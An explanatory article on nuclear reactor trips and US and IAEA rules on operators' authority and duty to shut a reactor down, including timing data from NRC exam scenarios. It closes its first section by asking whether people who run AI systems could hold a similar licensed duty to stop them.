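# Reactor operators' authority and duty to shut down a reactor, and whether AI operators could hold the same duty

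## Reactor trips and the people in the control room

A reactor trip, also called a scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor by inserting its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Staff at pressurised-water plants usually say "trip", and those at boiling-water plants say "scram". A person can trip the reactor by hand (a manual trip). The reactor protection system, a set of sensors, logic circuits and breakers, trips it automatically when a measured quantity such as coolant pressure passes a preset value, the setpoint (an automatic trip). In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) individually licenses the people who work a reactor's controls, and any of them may trip the reactor in an emergency without first asking a supervisor.

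### The chain reaction and the control rods

A reactor gets its heat from splitting atoms of uranium-235, a rare variety that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Power-plant fuel needs about 5%. By the figures in the NRC's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, a typical core holds around 60 tons of uranium, about three of them uranium-235. A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits. The fragments fly apart and produce heat by jostling the atoms around them. The split also releases two or three neutrons, each of which might split another nucleus.

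If every neutron released by fission caused another fission, power would climb exponentially. Most of them leak out of the core or are absorbed by material that does not split, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017), an introductory course for the agency's own staff. Whether the reaction grows depends on the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, which engineers write as k. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. Above 1 it grows, and below 1 it dies out. A reactor at k = 1 is called "critical", which is the normal condition of a plant making electricity.

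Control rods lower k because they contain strong neutron absorbers, most commonly boron or cadmium. Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* describes reactor start-up as slowly lifting the rods until the chain reaction can just sustain itself. A trip inserts all the rods at once and takes k well below 1 within seconds.

How the rods enter the core depends on the type of reactor. About two thirds of American power reactors are pressurised-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Their rods hang above the fuel and fall into it. The other third are boiling-water reactors, in which steam forms inside the reactor vessel and hydraulic pressure pushes the rods up from below.

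### From the switch to rods fully inserted

At a Westinghouse pressurised-water plant, the control rods hang from electromagnetic grippers that hold only while current flows. That current passes through two trip breakers, large electrical switches wired in series, so opening either one cuts power to all the grippers.

The operator begins by using a manual trip switch on the control board, which takes only as long as a hand movement. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) describes two such switches, either of which acts on both of the protection system's "trains", its duplicate and independent sets of circuits.

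Each train then opens its own breaker, which has two trip coils. The undervoltage coil keeps the breaker closed while the coil has power and releases it when the power is lost. The shunt trip coil has no power in normal operation and opens the breaker when it receives power. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, either coil is enough. The breaker opens in a fraction of a second.

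When the breaker opens, the voltage on the gripper coils decays and the rods drop. One plant's licence conditions, in an NRC document, allow each rod at most 2.4 seconds from the start of that decay until it enters the dashpot, the narrow stretch at the bottom of its path where trapped water cushions the landing. The limit applies with the coolant hot and every coolant pump running, which is a demanding test because the rods have to fall against coolant flowing up through the fuel. They then move more slowly through the dashpot. Together, these steps take perhaps three or four seconds from the operator's action until the rods are fully in, at a plant that only just meets its limit.

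Insertion times are about the same at boiling-water plants. Another set of NRC licence conditions allows hydraulically driven rods at most 2.5 seconds from the trip signal to 90% insertion. According to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that often criticises the industry, both manual and automatic trips fully insert the rods "within a handful of seconds".

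The undervoltage coil and the grippers both need electricity to hold on, so a loss of power to them drops the rods too. Having two breakers has also proved useful. On 6 January 1983, the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey was at 46% power when it got an automatic trip signal. One breaker stayed shut because of dirt or corrosion in the undervoltage relay, but the other opened and the reactor shut down, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, an analysis of the plant's event reports.

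Technicians have to test the breakers while the plant runs, so each breaker has a bypass breaker that keeps current flowing during the test. Because a bypass could prevent a trip, the designers interlocked the two bypass breakers so that both open if someone tries to close the second while the first is closed. Technicians don't test the manual switches at power, because operating either one trips the reactor.

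A trip ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat, called decay heat. The crew must keep removing this heat after the control rods are in, so a tripped reactor still needs people watching it and water, pumps or some other means of cooling.

### Who is on shift, and who answers to whom

A crew is on shift at all hours, and only licensed operators may work the reactor. The NRC's *Conduct of Operations* training slides list the minimum crew for a single-unit plant at power as two senior reactor operators, two reactor operators, two unlicensed floor operators and a technical advisor who can reach the control room within ten minutes. At least one senior reactor operator and a second licensed person must be in the control room.

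The reactor operators do the hands-on work. One of them, the "operator at the controls", watches the panels, makes the routine adjustments and may not leave the area in front of the boards until another operator takes over. The second runs tests and keeps the log, so that these jobs do not distract the first. Both answer to the unit supervisor, who holds a senior licence and gives the orders when something goes wrong. (Many plants use another title, such as control room supervisor.)

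The unit supervisor reports to the shift manager, who also holds a senior licence and is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant. The shift manager decides whether safety equipment is fit for service and reports events above a set threshold to plant management and the NRC. In an emergency, the shift manager makes the declaration and directs the response until a designated manager takes over. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013) also lists training the crew, approving absences and handing out discipline among the shift manager's duties.

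The shift technical advisor is outside this line of command. The post was created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted, because the regulator wanted someone on shift who understood reactor physics and thermodynamics. The advisor gives an independent assessment during abnormal conditions but has no authority over the crew. The job does not require an operator's licence, though many plants fill it with a licensed senior operator.

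Plant managers and the outage centre's staff work outside the control room and do not operate the controls. The outage centre coordinates work and keeps it to schedule when the plant is down for refuelling or repairs. Any job that could affect safe operation needs the approval of the crew on shift, and the decision formally belongs to the shift manager. But the shift manager is also an employee, and delaying a job may mean asking the people who decide on promotions to wait.

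Most visitors need permission to enter the control room, usually from the unit supervisor, but certain senior managers and NRC staff do not. The space right in front of the boards has its own boundary, often marked only by a differently coloured carpet. The reactor operator at the controls decides who may enter that space, even though nearly everyone else in the shift's chain of command is senior to that operator.

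In normal running, an operator may not change reactor power alone. Under the NRC manual, the unit supervisor approves every change "other than in an emergency", a second licensed operator checks it, and a senior licence holder oversees it. The same list says all licensed operators are expected to take conservative action, "including manual scram", when they meet abnormal reactor conditions. The manual describes typical practice, and each company writes its own version of these procedures.

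### Technical specifications

The technical specifications are the part of a plant's licence that sets its operating limits and the action required when the plant does not meet one. The company derives the limits from its safety analysis, and the NRC attaches the specifications to the operating licence. This makes the limits binding, so the company cannot relax them by rewriting a procedure.

The rod-drop limit of 2.4 seconds comes from such a document and shows the usual layout. The limiting condition is the drop time. The applicability gives the plant states in which the limit applies, here start-up and power operation. The action requires the crew to get any slow rod back within the limit before starting up. The surveillance requirement is to demonstrate the drop time by testing.

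Many actions have a time limit. The NRC set one for repairing the two devices that open a trip breaker, the undervoltage coil and the shunt trip. If one of them fails, the plant may keep running for up to 48 hours while staff repair it. The NRC reasoned that the other device would very probably open the breaker if needed during that time. If the repair takes longer, the crew must treat the whole breaker as out of service, and tighter restrictions apply.

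Breaking a limit therefore does not usually require a trip. If a required action is not completed, the operators usually shut the reactor down in an orderly way over several hours, lowering power step by step. Some conditions do require an immediate trip, and operators must know from memory which ones do.

### Ability, permission, obligation and protection from reversal

When people say that an operator "can" shut down a reactor, they can easily confuse four things: the ability to trip it, permission to do so, a duty to do so, and protection from having a superior reverse the decision. A person can have any one of these without the others.

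The ability to trip a reactor depends on the plant's wiring and is separate from the authority to do so. A technician who botches a test of the protection circuits can trip a reactor by accident, with no authority over it. Fully licensed operators can also be unable to trip one. At Salem 1 in February 1983, both trip breakers stayed closed after an automatic trip signal, and the operators tripped the plant by hand 25 seconds later. According to the NRC, the manual trip worked because it activated the shunt devices as well as the undervoltage attachments, which had jammed. If the shunt devices had also failed, the operators could not have tripped the reactor with that switch.

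Rules determine what each person in the control room is permitted to do. A visiting executive with no licence could reach the switch but is not permitted to touch it. The operator at the controls needs the unit supervisor's approval for a small change of power but not for an emergency trip. Permission to trip the reactor still leaves the operator room for judgement. If two instruments disagree and no limit has been crossed, an operator who distrusts them may be free either to trip the reactor or to watch for another minute.

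A duty to shut down the reactor removes that freedom. Once a stated condition arises, an operator who holds off breaches the duty, whatever they think of the odds. The duty is firmer in a licence condition, which the regulator can enforce against the company, than in a company procedure that "expects" conservative action.

Protection from reversal is the hardest of the four to see from the control panel, because nobody can stop a trip once the rods have dropped. A superior who wants a different outcome can order the crew to hold off beforehand, or phone to ask whether they are sure. After the trip, the superior can press for a quick restart or issue a reprimand that makes the next operator hesitate. An operator can have a working switch, clear permission and a written duty, and still lack this protection. The duty is then weaker than it looks, because the operator who carries it out also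 bears the consequences.

An AI operator, meaning a person on duty who runs an AI system, may well have a command that stops it, but the command only makes them able to do so. Could that person also hold a licensed duty to stop the system under stated conditions, without needing permission and even if a superior disagrees?

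## The operator's licence and the rules that give authority to trip

A reactor operator in the United States gets the authority to trip the reactor from several documents that differ widely in legal force. Federal regulations specify who may work the controls and how many licensed people must be on shift. An industry standard, which companies have promised the NRC they will follow, covers how a plant should divide responsibility among its staff. At the FitzPatrick plant in New York, the plainest instruction to shut the reactor down was in the company's own control room orders.

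### The personal licence

The NRC's regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), where "10 CFR 55.53" means section 53 of Part 55. Part 55, which the NRC publishes as *Operators' Licenses*, requires a licence to work as an "operator" or "senior operator". These are the control room's reactor operator and senior reactor operator. An operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other licensed operators.

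The NRC defines "controls" as "apparatus and mechanisms the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level" of a reactor. Reactivity measures how far k is from 1, so the definition covers anything that makes the chain reaction grow or die out, including the manual trip switch. A licence that covers those controls therefore includes permission to use the switch, and Part 55 has no separate permission for tripping.

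A candidate for this licence needs a future employer to ask the NRC in writing for the examination, certify the candidate's training and show that it needs another operator. The candidate must have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the plant or on a simulator that copies it, and must then pass a written examination, an operating test and a medical. Someone who fails must wait two months before trying again, six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Trainees may work the controls without a licence if a licensed operator is present and directing them.

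*Conditions of licenses*, in the government's online code (eCFR), lists the current conditions the NRC attaches to every operator's licence. The holder can't transfer the licence or use it at another plant. To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under an active operator, including a full tour of the plant, before going back to the controls. The conditions also require a medical every two years and continuing retraining, ban alcohol inside the plant's protected area, and give the holder 30 days to tell the NRC of a felony conviction.

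The licence condition most relevant to tripping requires the holder to observe all applicable rules, regulations and orders of the Commission. It therefore places the obligation on the individual as well as the company. Part 55 also has its own sections on revoking licences, violations and criminal penalties.

None of the conditions specifies when an operator should trip the reactor. Part 55 comes closest in its definition of "actively performing the functions" of an operator, which means that a person holds a licensed shift position and "carries out and is responsible for the duties covered by that position". The NRC licenses operators and makes them answerable for the duties of their position, but those duties must be defined elsewhere.

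### Who must be at the controls

Section 50.54 of the same title sets conditions on the company's licence to run the plant. In that section "licensee" means the company, whereas in Part 55 it means the individual operator.

In the 2009 text of the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, paragraph (i) forbids the company to let anyone without a licence work the controls, apart from trainees and a few other exceptions. Paragraph (k) requires an operator or senior operator at the controls at all times while the plant is operating. Paragraph (l) requires the company to name senior operators to direct the others. Paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew, which depends on how many reactors the site has and how many are running. Whenever any reactor on the site contains fuel, a senior operator with responsibility for the whole plant must be on site.

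According to the NRC training manual, technical specifications let a crew run below its minimum size for up to two hours when someone falls ill, provided that the company acts at once to fill the gap. This allowance covers only the size of the crew, and it would be a strained reading to say that it lets a company leave the controls of a running reactor unattended.

The crew rules ensure that someone with permission to use the trip switch is always within reach of it. Without them, there could be nobody at the controls with that permission when a trip was needed, such as during the night, even if the authority to trip were clearly defined.

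Paragraph (j) gives the operator a stronger authority, a veto over the use of equipment that can affect the reactor's power but doesn't count as a control. At a pressurised-water plant, for example, opening a large steam valve cools the water returning to the core, which raises power. Nobody may work such equipment without the "knowledge and consent" of the licensed person at the controls, even if that person is the most junior licence holder on the crew. The veto covers raising or disturbing power, but paragraphs (i) to (m) contain no corresponding sentence about shutting the reactor down.

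Those paragraphs also do not protect operators from commercial pressure, although other rules are relevant to pressure in the control room. Paragraph (a) does protect the staff who check the quality of the plant's work. If a company reorganises them without asking the NRC first, it must preserve their "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

### An industry standard and how it comes to bind

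A standard on how to run a plant, written by engineers and plant staff, ranks below the regulations. Its use is "entirely voluntary", according to the 2012 edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase*.

The 2012 foreword also tells the standard's rather tangled history. A subcommittee whose members had mostly run power reactors began drafting it in 1969. The NRC endorsed a draft in a document that it later called Regulatory Guide 1.33, and the draft became ANSI N18.7-1972, named after the American National Standards Institute. A new edition followed in 1976, and the NRC endorsed that too. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the society worked the administrative lessons into an edition of 1982, which it called ANS-3.2, and it published further revisions in 1988, 1994 and 2006. The NRC never revised Regulatory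 Guide 1.33 to endorse any of those four. As a result, in 2012 the endorsed standard for running plants was still the one from 1976, three years before the accident. (The NRC put many of the lessons into force by other routes, among them the shift technical advisor and new emergency procedures.)

A voluntary standard becomes binding on a company when the company commits to it. A regulatory guide describes an NRC-accepted way to meet a regulation, but companies can propose another, as many did with this guide. The company writes its choice into a description of its quality assurance programme (the checks that keep the plant's work up to standard), and the NRC reviews and accepts that description. After that, paragraph (a) of § 50.54 requires the company to get the NRC's approval before making any change to the programme that reduces its commitments. It can make other changes without asking.

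This makes a commitment an odd halfway thing. The company chose it, and could have chosen differently, but can't quietly drop it.

### The instruction to shut the reactor down

In 1994 NRC inspectors watched operators at the FitzPatrick plant take their requalification test on the simulator. They were concerned that the shift supervisor could not keep a broad view of the plant while directing both the emergency procedures and the emergency plan. The NRC asked the company to set out who was responsible for what. The New York Power Authority's *Inspection Report No. 50-333/94-13 Response* (1994) enclosed the standing order that defined each post.

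That order gives the same instruction to the shift supervisor (the equivalent of the shift manager), the assistant shift supervisor, the senior nuclear operator and the nuclear control operator, who stays at the panels. Each must start a shutdown "when it is determined" that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, or when a measured quantity passes a protection setpoint "and an automatic shutdown does not occur". Part 55 makes operators answerable for the duties of their position but leaves those duties undefined, and the order specifies them by classing these responsibilities and authorities as "Licensed Duties".

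An operator can easily check the setpoint condition by comparing a reading with a number and seeing whether the rods have gone in. The jeopardy condition takes judgement, and the company doesn't specify whose. The more natural reading is that each of the four decides for themselves, because the sentence appears in full in each person's own list of responsibilities. On a narrower reading, the supervisor determines that the reactor is in danger and the control operator only carries out the shutdown, but the company could have written "when the shift supervisor determines" if it had meant that.

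The instruction depends on a person's post on shift, not just on holding a senior licence. The operations manager and the assistant operations manager must both hold a senior licence, but their lists of duties don't include the instruction. Neither does the list for the shift technical advisor, who makes recommendations to the shift supervisor. Unlicensed operators out in the plant must report abnormal conditions to the control room.

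The company left a conflict in the order unresolved. The nuclear control operator must "take direction from the person having Command Decision Responsibility and Authority", who is normally the shift supervisor. If the supervisor says to wait but the control operator believes the reactor is in danger, both this line and the shutdown instruction apply, and the order doesn't rank them. The shutdown instruction looks stronger, since it deals with a specific emergency and makes no exception for contrary orders. Still, a sentence stating which takes priority would have helped an operator with only a few seconds to decide.

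The operations manager may also appoint a qualified person to take over command from the shift supervisor "if required". The manager could use this power to replace a supervisor who was too willing, or not willing enough, to shut down the reactor. The instruction would still apply to the other three posts, which is one good reason to give the duty to several people.

FitzPatrick's order is over thirty years old and comes from one plant, and companies write these documents differently. Its reference list includes the 1972 edition of N18.7 and the 1982 edition of ANS-3.2. The standard is therefore a plausible source for the shutdown sentence, though the order does not link the two.

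### Whether a trip needs anyone's approval

Federal rules do require approval for one kind of emergency action. Under § 50.54(x) and (y), a company may depart from a licence condition or a technical specification in an emergency, but at least a senior operator must approve the step beforehand. The NRC has carried this arrangement into its new rules for advanced plants. Under those rules, published in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and there must be no action within the licence that would obviously protect people equally well.

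Suppose the technical specifications require a certain cooling system to stay in service, and during an accident the crew finds that the system is making things worse. A reactor operator may be the one who notices and may be nearest the switch, but turning the system off would depart from the licence, so a senior operator has to agree first.

Tripping the reactor doesn't depart from the licence. When a plant can't meet its technical specifications, the required actions generally end in shutdown, so a trip only brings the plant sooner to a condition its licence already allows. The rule requiring approval for emergency departures from the licence therefore doesn't apply to a trip, and neither § 50.54(i) to (m) nor the conditions on an operator's personal licence require approval for one. At FitzPatrick, the company went further and directly instructed the control operator to trip the reactor,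 with no step for consulting a supervisor.

This freedom is for emergencies. In normal operation the unit supervisor approves power changes, as the NRC's training manual describes, and shutting down a healthy reactor without cause would be a very large one. To trip the reactor, an operator needs reason to think it is in trouble, or a condition that calls for a trip, but does not need anyone else to agree with that judgment.

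The FitzPatrick order also lets control room staff depart from approved procedures when "immediate and unforeseen action is required to ensure equipment or personnel safety". That passage does not mention approval. A company can relax its procedures in this way because it wrote them, but licence conditions belong to the NRC, which sets the terms on which anyone may break them.

The different treatment makes sense because the two mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary trip loses electricity and puts some strain on the plant, while an unnecessary departure from the licence may switch off something that was protecting the public. Asking permission also takes time, and a manual trip is most valuable when time is short. Any trip leaves the crew with work and some risk, because decay heat must still be removed, but the designers planned for that risk.

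### Law, commitment and company policy

These documents differ in who can change them, which is a fair test of how firmly each one holds.

| Document | Who controls it | Legal standing | Bearing on a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 55 and § 50.54 | NRC, by regulation | Law | Who may work the controls, and who must be present |
| Technical specifications | Company proposes, NRC approves | Binding part of the plant's licence | Operating limits and required actions |
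| ANSI N18.7, later ANS-3.2 | Standards committee | Voluntary until a company commits to it | How a plant organises its staff and procedures |
| Regulatory Guide 1.33 | NRC | Guidance | Endorses the 1976 edition of N18.7 |
| Quality assurance programme | Company, with NRC acceptance | Commitment that the company can't reduce without approval | Makes the chosen standard apply at the plant |
| Standing order or conduct-of-operations procedure | Plant management | Company policy | Which posts must shut the reactor down |

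The law thus permits operators to use the trip switch, but the explicit instruction to use it comes, at least at FitzPatrick, from company policy. The order enclosed in the 1994 letter was the twenty-third revision. The plant's review committee considered it on 22 December 1993, plant management signed it, and it took effect on 28 December. No NRC signature appears among the approvals.

The company might not have been able to delete the shutdown sentence as easily. If the sentence carried out a commitment to the standard, removing it might have reduced that commitment, and the company would then have needed the NRC's approval. Company policy also matters to the NRC. Under its training manual, inspectors and examiners are to study a plant's procedures before they visit, and those procedures "weigh significantly" when they assess how operators perform. An operator who ignored the sentence would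 have trouble justifying that to the company or the NRC.

A licence supplies only a small part of this arrangement, which matters to anyone hoping to copy it elsewhere. Under the NRC's Part 55 alone, operators would be examined, medically fit, personally accountable and permitted to trip the reactor, but no rule would oblige them to do so.

### International guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes safety standards that countries can use in their own regulations. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind countries only in operations that the agency assists. The IAEA's 2022 guide *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* covers the same topics as an American conduct-of-operations procedure, in recommendations phrased with "should".

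The IAEA guide recommends wider powers for the shift supervisor than the American rules spell out. Outside normal working hours, the supervisor should take on the plant manager's responsibilities, with authority to "resolve any problem that might affect the safe operation of the plant". Nobody on site at night could then overrule the supervisor's decision to shut down. The guide also recommends having an authorised reactor operator at the controls at all times, as § 50.54 requires.

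The international guide's recommended duties for control room operators include tripping the reactor by hand when the automatic trip has failed, and "in other cases as stipulated in the operating procedures". The first duty matches FitzPatrick, but the guide has no equivalent to the instruction to shut down whenever the reactor's safety is in jeopardy. An operator facing something that no procedure covers would instead look to another listed duty, reporting "anomalies or uncertainties in the plant state" to the shift supervisor. Read literally, the American company's rules left more to the control operator's own judgement than the international guide does.

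The gap may be small in practice, because a plant can write "trip if in doubt" into its procedures, and the guide's wording then covers that case too. The guide also quotes an IAEA requirement that companies encourage a questioning attitude and "appropriate and conservative decisions" among plant staff. But where the duty depends entirely on procedures, the people who write them decide how much discretion the operator has.

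Countries also differ over whether operators need a personal licence. The IAEA notes that "in some States" certain shift positions are subject to licensing, and otherwise refers to "authorized" operators. The agency is revising its "shall" requirements, which are worded as binding, and has sent member states a draft for comment. Under that draft, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, certain operating positions "may require formal authorization or a licence". A plant can therefore give someone the duty to trip the reactor without a regulator having licensed that person individually.

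The IAEA draft's rule on operating outside the limits follows the same logic as the American emergency rule. A company must not exceed its limits intentionally. If circumstances force it to, it needs formal instructions based on a safety analysis, approval from the licensed shift supervisor on duty and a report to the regulator. A trip doesn't need these approvals because it shuts the reactor down rather than running it outside the limits.

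### Generally licensed reactor operators under Part 53

On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional set of rules for licensing new commercial reactors. The NRC had said the rules would take effect 30 days after publication. A company that chooses Part 53 must follow one of two sets of staffing rules, depending on how much its reactor design relies on people.

For designs that still rely on operators to help control accidents, the system is close to the one in Part 55, with operators and senior operators who hold individual licences from the NRC. Under eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), such a licence lasts six years, but it ends sooner if the holder leaves the company or the company determines that the holder no longer needs it. An employer can therefore end a licence without the NRC finding any fault with the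 operator, which limits how much independence a personal licence can give.

The new arrangement is for plants that can get through accidents without human help, which the NRC calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires such a plant to meet its safety limits without relying on human action. The company must support this with a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic study of what could go wrong and how likely it is. Equipment failures must not create a need for manual operation, and the safety features must withstand credible human errors, including failures to act.

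The people who run such a plant are "generally licensed reactor operators". Perkins Coie, an American law firm, notes that they replace the individually licensed operators that plants have traditionally needed. The regulation itself grants the general licence to anyone whose job may involve working that plant's controls and who keeps to the restrictions, so no one applies for it. The company trains and examines these operators, and sends the NRC a list of their names once a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of individual applicability* (2026), the licence stops applying when the person leaves such a job. The NRC can also suspend it for an individual, for example over conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation.

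The company must make sure that these operators are qualified in eight areas, one of which is to "initiate a reactor shutdown from necessary locations". The wording does not confine them to a control room. FitzPatrick's shift supervisor similarly had to keep enough people on shift to shut the plant down from outside the control room. This requirement is about ability, while permission to work the controls comes from the general licence. A duty would have to come from another clause, which requires a generally licensed operator to comply with the operating procedures and other conditions in the plant's licence. If those procedures require the operator to shut down in a given case, failing to do so breaches the operator's own licence as well as company policy. This clause ties the operator to the procedures more directly than the standard conditions in § 55.53, which refer to the Commission's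 rules, regulations and orders, and to any further conditions it may impose.

The NRC was willing to drop the individual examination and licence at a plant whose safety case needs nobody to act, but it kept the requirement that someone on the staff can shut the reactor down. The NRC does not explain this requirement in the rule. A sensible reason is that a safety analysis covers only the events analysts thought of, and a person who can stop the reactor can protect against the others.

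Generally licensed operators have no senior grade above them because their licence also covers directing one another's work. A generally licensed operator can therefore approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence, which at older plants requires a senior operator, and may also have the power to trip the reactor.

Part 53 also gives the operator less control over what others do. Section 50.54(j) requires the operator's knowledge and consent before anyone operates other equipment that could affect power, but Part 53 requires only that an operator is monitoring plant conditions at the time. That requirement does not apply during load following, when the reactor's output changes with electricity demand. Instead, an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with more cautious setpoints than usual must be "immediately capable of refusing demands" that could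 threaten safe operation.

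## When an operator must trip, and how the decision is made

An operator may have any of four reasons to trip a reactor by hand: a measured quantity has passed its setpoint and no automatic trip has followed, the technical specifications require an immediate shutdown, a written procedure calls for a trip, or the operator judges that the reactor is in danger, whether or not any document covers the case. How much the operator must decide ranges from almost nothing in the first case to nearly everything in the last.

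### Four reasons to trip

When a reading has passed its setpoint and the rods are still out, the operator must trip the reactor and only has to notice the failure. This happened at Salem 1 in 1983, when the trip breakers stayed shut. Operators still need some judgement, because one bad instrument can set off similar alarms. The NRC's *Scenario Outline* for a licensing exam at Monticello, a boiling-water plant in Minnesota, includes a power monitor that fails while the crew is raising power. An automatic scram alarm comes on, and a blown fuse sends a single control rod into the core. But only one of the protection system's two channels has tripped, and the failed monitor still shows the same power as its neighbours. The right response is to stop raising power, bypass the monitor and reset the channel, without tripping the reactor.

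A technical specification that requires an immediate shutdown leaves the operator almost as little discretion, although the operator has to know the limit and recognise that the plant has passed it. At Hanbit 1 in South Korea in 2019, power rose past such a limit and the crew kept the reactor running for hours. Most specifications give a deadline instead. In the Monticello exam, an emergency cooling system starts when it isn't needed and the crew shuts it off, while the system that could replace it is already out for maintenance. The senior operator has to work out that the specifications now require an orderly shutdown within 24 hours rather than an immediate scram.

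Written trip criteria cover problems that may be far from any protection setpoint. *EOP-TRIP-1*, a set of unofficial study notes on Salem's trip procedure, says the crew trips the reactor if four or more circulators (the pumps that push cooling water through the condenser) are out of service when power is above a low threshold. The crew also trips it if a reactor coolant pump's motor bearing gets hotter than 175 °F. The operator has to find the right procedure and decide what to do about a bearing at 170 °F and rising. Monticello's procedure for a steam leak leaves more to the crew's judgment. The crew must scram *before* temperature, radiation or water level in the affected area passes its maximum safe value, but chooses how much earlier to act.

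When no document supplies a number, the operator must use judgement, guided only by the general instruction to trip when the reactor is in jeopardy. The evidence might be two odd readings and a pump that didn't respond. Plant staff try to reduce the number of such cases in advance. Under the typical rules in the NRC's training manual, when equipment is degrading but has not reached any threshold in the procedures, a team from operations and engineering sets interim action levels and decides what the crew should do at each. The night shift then has a number to go by. This works only when the problem develops slowly enough for the team to meet.

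### A manual trip, step by step

In the Monticello steam leak, for example, an alarm signals high temperature near the steam line of an emergency cooling pump, and then a radiation alarm goes off.

The operator silences the alarm, reports it to the unit supervisor and takes any immediate action it calls for. The operator then checks that no other alarm arrived at the same time, because a second one can easily be missed, before acknowledging the alarm and turning to its written procedure. Because immediate actions come before the procedure, an operator who sees good reason to trip does not have to consult it first.

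The alarm procedure includes a comparison with other instruments that measure the same thing. An event in the NRC's *Classify an Emergency Plan Event*, a set of exam papers from December 2015 for Fort Calhoun, a pressurised-water plant in Nebraska, shows why. One of two pressure channels drifts high over 15 minutes. The pressure controls respond to the false reading by lowering the real pressure, so the healthy channel sounds its alarm about two minutes before the faulty one. An operator who assumed that the first channel to alarm was the faulty one would be wrong. The crew is expected to check every available pressure reading and move control to the healthy channel, without tripping the reactor.

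At Monticello the cross-check confirms a real leak. The crew tries to close the two valves that would isolate it, but one won't close and the other closes but reopens. The senior operator directs a scram. The reactor operator pushes the manual scram buttons, turns the mode switch to "shutdown" and reports aloud that the reactor has scrammed, the switch is in shutdown and all rods are in. A second operator announces the scram to the plant, checks the electrical supplies and trips the turbine.

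Operators perform the first of these steps from memory. In a simulator study the NRC published in 2016, four American crews began their immediate actions within about 12 seconds of the trip. They then went through the emergency procedure to catch anything they had missed.

Low power alone does not confirm that a reactor has tripped. At Salem, *EOP-TRIP-1* requires that, when the supervisor reads the step, power is below 5%, the reading on the more sensitive neutron detectors is falling, and the rate of change is negative. One exam question describes a reactor that fails to trip while running at 4% power, so it meets the 5% test even though it has not tripped.

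### When the rods stay out

If the reactor does not trip, the Salem crew works through another memorised list:

1. Turn the main trip switches.
2. Press the separate pushbuttons for the trip breakers.
3. Open the two breakers that supply the motor-generator sets, the machines that power the rod grippers.
4. Trip the turbine.
5. Drive the rods in with their own motors.
6. Close the main steam lines.

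The first three steps all aim to cut the current to the grippers, and opening the supply breakers can do so even if both trip breakers have jammed. Tripping the turbine and closing the steam lines save water in the steam generators, which remove the reactor's heat. Driving in a Westinghouse rod with about 230 steps of travel takes nearly five minutes at 48 steps a minute, a speed mentioned in the same 4% exam question, while the rod would fall the same distance in a few seconds.

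A supervisor can also send someone to open the trip breakers by hand. If every attempt to trip the reactor from the control room fails, the crew moves to a separate procedure for a reactor that is still producing power.

Boiling-water plants need a different list, because their hydraulic rods have no gripper current to cut. In a second Monticello exam scenario, the scram fails and the crew enters the "failure to scram" procedure. The backup system, alternate rod insertion, then actuates and inserts the rods, and the crew can leave the procedure. If the rods still won't move, the crew can pump a boron solution into the reactor to absorb neutrons.

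Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) tested that step by timing operators on the training simulator for LaSalle, a boiling-water plant in Illinois, and reported the work in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*. Their drills included a failure to scram in which the cue for injecting boron was a high temperature alarm in the suppression pool, the body of water that condenses steam from the reactor. A reactor that keeps running heats that pool, which can absorb only a limited amount of heat.

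### How long a drifting reading leaves

The time left before an automatic trip is the gap between the current reading and the trip setpoint, divided by the rate at which the reading is changing. Suppose a steam generator's water level is 65% and falling by 0.8 percentage points a second, and the automatic trip acts at 20%. The operator has 45 ÷ 0.8, or about 56, seconds before the automatic trip. If an alarm sounds at 60%, it sounds after about six seconds. An operator who then takes 15 seconds to compare gauges and reach the switch trips the reactor at about 21 seconds, with the level near 48%, about 35 seconds before the automatic trip would act.

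At 0.8 points a *minute*, covering the same distance takes 56 minutes, which is long enough to look for the fault, call an engineer and reduce power in an orderly way. Because the rate matters so much, operators report a reading together with its trend.

Tripping the reactor half a minute before the protection system does can give the crew much more time to respond if other equipment fails. The NRC's 2016 study used nearly this event. Its crews ran a simulated Westinghouse plant at full power, and two minutes in, all the main feedwater pumps stopped. The water level would reach the 20% setpoint for an automatic trip in 50 to 60 seconds. The backup pumps then failed too, one of them while its gauge showed full flow. The crew's remaining option was "feed and bleed", pumping emergency water into the reactor and letting it out through relief valves. The study's analysts allowed 45 minutes to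 start this after an early manual trip, but only 13 minutes after an automatic one.

A rough calculation explains the difference. The reactor boils water at full power until the trip. Fifteen minutes later, decay heat is around 2% of full power. Thirty-five seconds at full power therefore boils off about as much water as half an hour of decay heat.

| Crew | Time from loss of feedwater to manual trip | Time from trip to feed and bleed | Steam generator level at that point |
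|---|---|---|---|
| R | 29 s | 15 min 45 s | 46% |
| Q | 37 s | 17 min 14 s | 41% |
| S | 37 s | 12 min 4 s | 45% |
| T | 51 s | 10 min 3 s | 37% |

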